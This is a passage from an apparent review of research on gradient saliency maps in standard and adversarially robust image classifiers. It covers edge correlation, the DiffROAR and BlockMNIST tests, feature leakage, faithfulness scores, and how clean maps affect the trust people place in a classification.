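Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how closely saliency maps match image edges for Swin-B on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They computed edge strength at each pixel by summing the squares of the image's horizontal and vertical derivatives. They then correlated its logarithm with the logarithm of the saliency map, which they computed from the gradient of the target class's logit. Multiplying a map by a constant adds the same amount to every logarithm, so it does not affect the correlation.

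| Training | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 | Mean correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 51.58% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 56.16% | +0.56 |
| Penalty on gradient direction | 35.02% | +0.61 |

The standard model's gradients tend to be largest in flat areas of the picture, while the robust models' are largest near edges. The correlations for loss gradients are almost the same in the first three rows, and the spread between images is about 0.15, so the change of sign is far too large to be chance and is strong evidence that the two kinds of model have different patterns of sensitivity.

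The model trained with a gradient penalty, without any adversarial examples, had the same correlation as the adversarially trained model. The last row shows that a closer match with edges does not mean more robustness. That model was trained directly to align its logit gradients with edges, and it had the highest correlation but was less robust than the other two trained for robustness.

Edge correlation does not test faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model uses. An edge detector would have a perfect correlation without using the classifier at all. The edge maps also include background edges, which may have nothing to do with the class.

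### Do large gradients mark the features a model uses?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), tested this more directly with a method they called DiffROAR. It works as follows:

1. Train a standard or robust model and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the predicted class's logit gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
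3. Train a new network on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the bottom-k accuracy from the top-k accuracy. A positive result means that pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class.

Only the order of the pixels matters, so the method is scale-invariant. Shah and colleagues averaged the results over five runs.

For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when k was below 40%, meaning that new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. The gradients of simpler standard networks were mostly no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST, but they were better on photographs of house numbers.

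Robust models did much better than standard ones. Their differences were mostly positive for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training, and grew with the attack budget. On the house-number dataset, with 10% of the pixels, robust models beat standard ones by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. The results also held for loss gradients.

Retraining makes this evidence less direct, because the new network may rely on different features from the original. The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. If a robust model's strongest pixels trace the outline of a horse, a new network could learn to recognise the horse from that outline without using the pixel values, which could favour robust models.

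To test the idea on images where the informative part is known, Shah and colleagues made a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the pixels in the uninformative block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, which shows that they relied on the digit.

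The standard networks' gradients nonetheless highlighted both blocks, while the gradients of networks trained against ℓ2 attacks highlighted the digit and largely left out the other block. ℓ2 training did not raise Hoyer sparsity on CIFAR-10, so a map can probably become more focused without becoming sparser by that measure.

Shah and colleagues call the standard networks' behaviour feature leakage, meaning that the gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit in the top block, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only that block. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. In that setting, ordinary training can produce a classifier whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal could appear and zero everywhere else.

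A small experiment shows the same thing. Each input has ten values: one of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. A standard network had equally large gradients at all five possible positions, while an adversarially trained one clearly highlighted the position that held the signal.

A leaking gradient correctly shows that the score would change if a signal appeared in the other block. It is misleading only if read as a picture of what the model used for this prediction. On BlockMNIST, adversarial training made the gradient a closer match to what the model used, but Shah and colleagues left open how it does so.

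Bhusal and colleagues found smaller gains with another test of faithfulness. They removed the pixels that each map ranked as most important, filled them in from neighbouring pixels with some noise, and measured how far performance dropped without retraining the model. A higher score means a larger drop and a more faithful map.

| Dataset | Gradient, standard | Gradient, robust | Integrated gradients, standard | Integrated gradients, robust |
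|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The robust model has a higher score in three of the six comparisons. In the other three, the scores are equal or differ by 0.01. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training made the gradient maps much more concentrated but not more faithful by this test.

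### When a clean map misleads

Margeloiu and colleagues show several failures in their skin-lesion maps. Some of the robust models' maps highlighted hairs or dark regions of the skin, and others were noisy. In every example, the model classified the image correctly.

When a map highlights hairs, either the model uses the hairs and the map has faithfully exposed a fault in the model, or the model ignores them and the map is wrong. Nobody can tell which by looking at the map, and the same is true of a map that neatly highlights the lesion. A better test would be to remove the hairs from the photograph and check whether the prediction changes.

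The perturbation budget used in training also affects the map. For one photograph, the map from the model with an ℓ2 budget of 1 mostly highlighted hairs, and with larger budgets the highlighting shifted towards the lesion. A budget of 4 gave fairly clear maps for three photographs but a noisy one for a fourth. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best budget. But choosing the budget that gives the clearest map for each image would mean using different models to explain different predictions, and the clearest map might not describe the model that someone plans to use.

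A cleaner map does not necessarily mean a more robust model. Margeloiu and colleagues took a robust ResNet-18 and continued training roughly the second half of the network on clean images. This raised accuracy by 3% and made the gradient maps less noisy than the original model's. Ordinary training does nothing to preserve robustness, so the network with the cleaner maps may well have been less robust.

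Robust models can also produce clean maps for classes that are not in the picture. Lunk and colleagues took a photograph of a hummingbird and plotted the logit gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The standard ResNet-50 produced noisy maps, while the adversarially trained models produced sparser and more structured ones, as they had for the correct class. These maps may correctly show which pixels affect the "tennis ball" score, but their clarity is not evidence that the picture contains a tennis ball.

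People nevertheless trust a classification more when its gradient map is clean. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with computer vision experience gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without telling them which model each map came from. The students rated their agreement with a statement that they trusted the classification, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for the standard models, 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with the filter. Yet the standard models were the most accurate on unperturbed images, at about 90% on both datasets, compared with about 80% for the other two.
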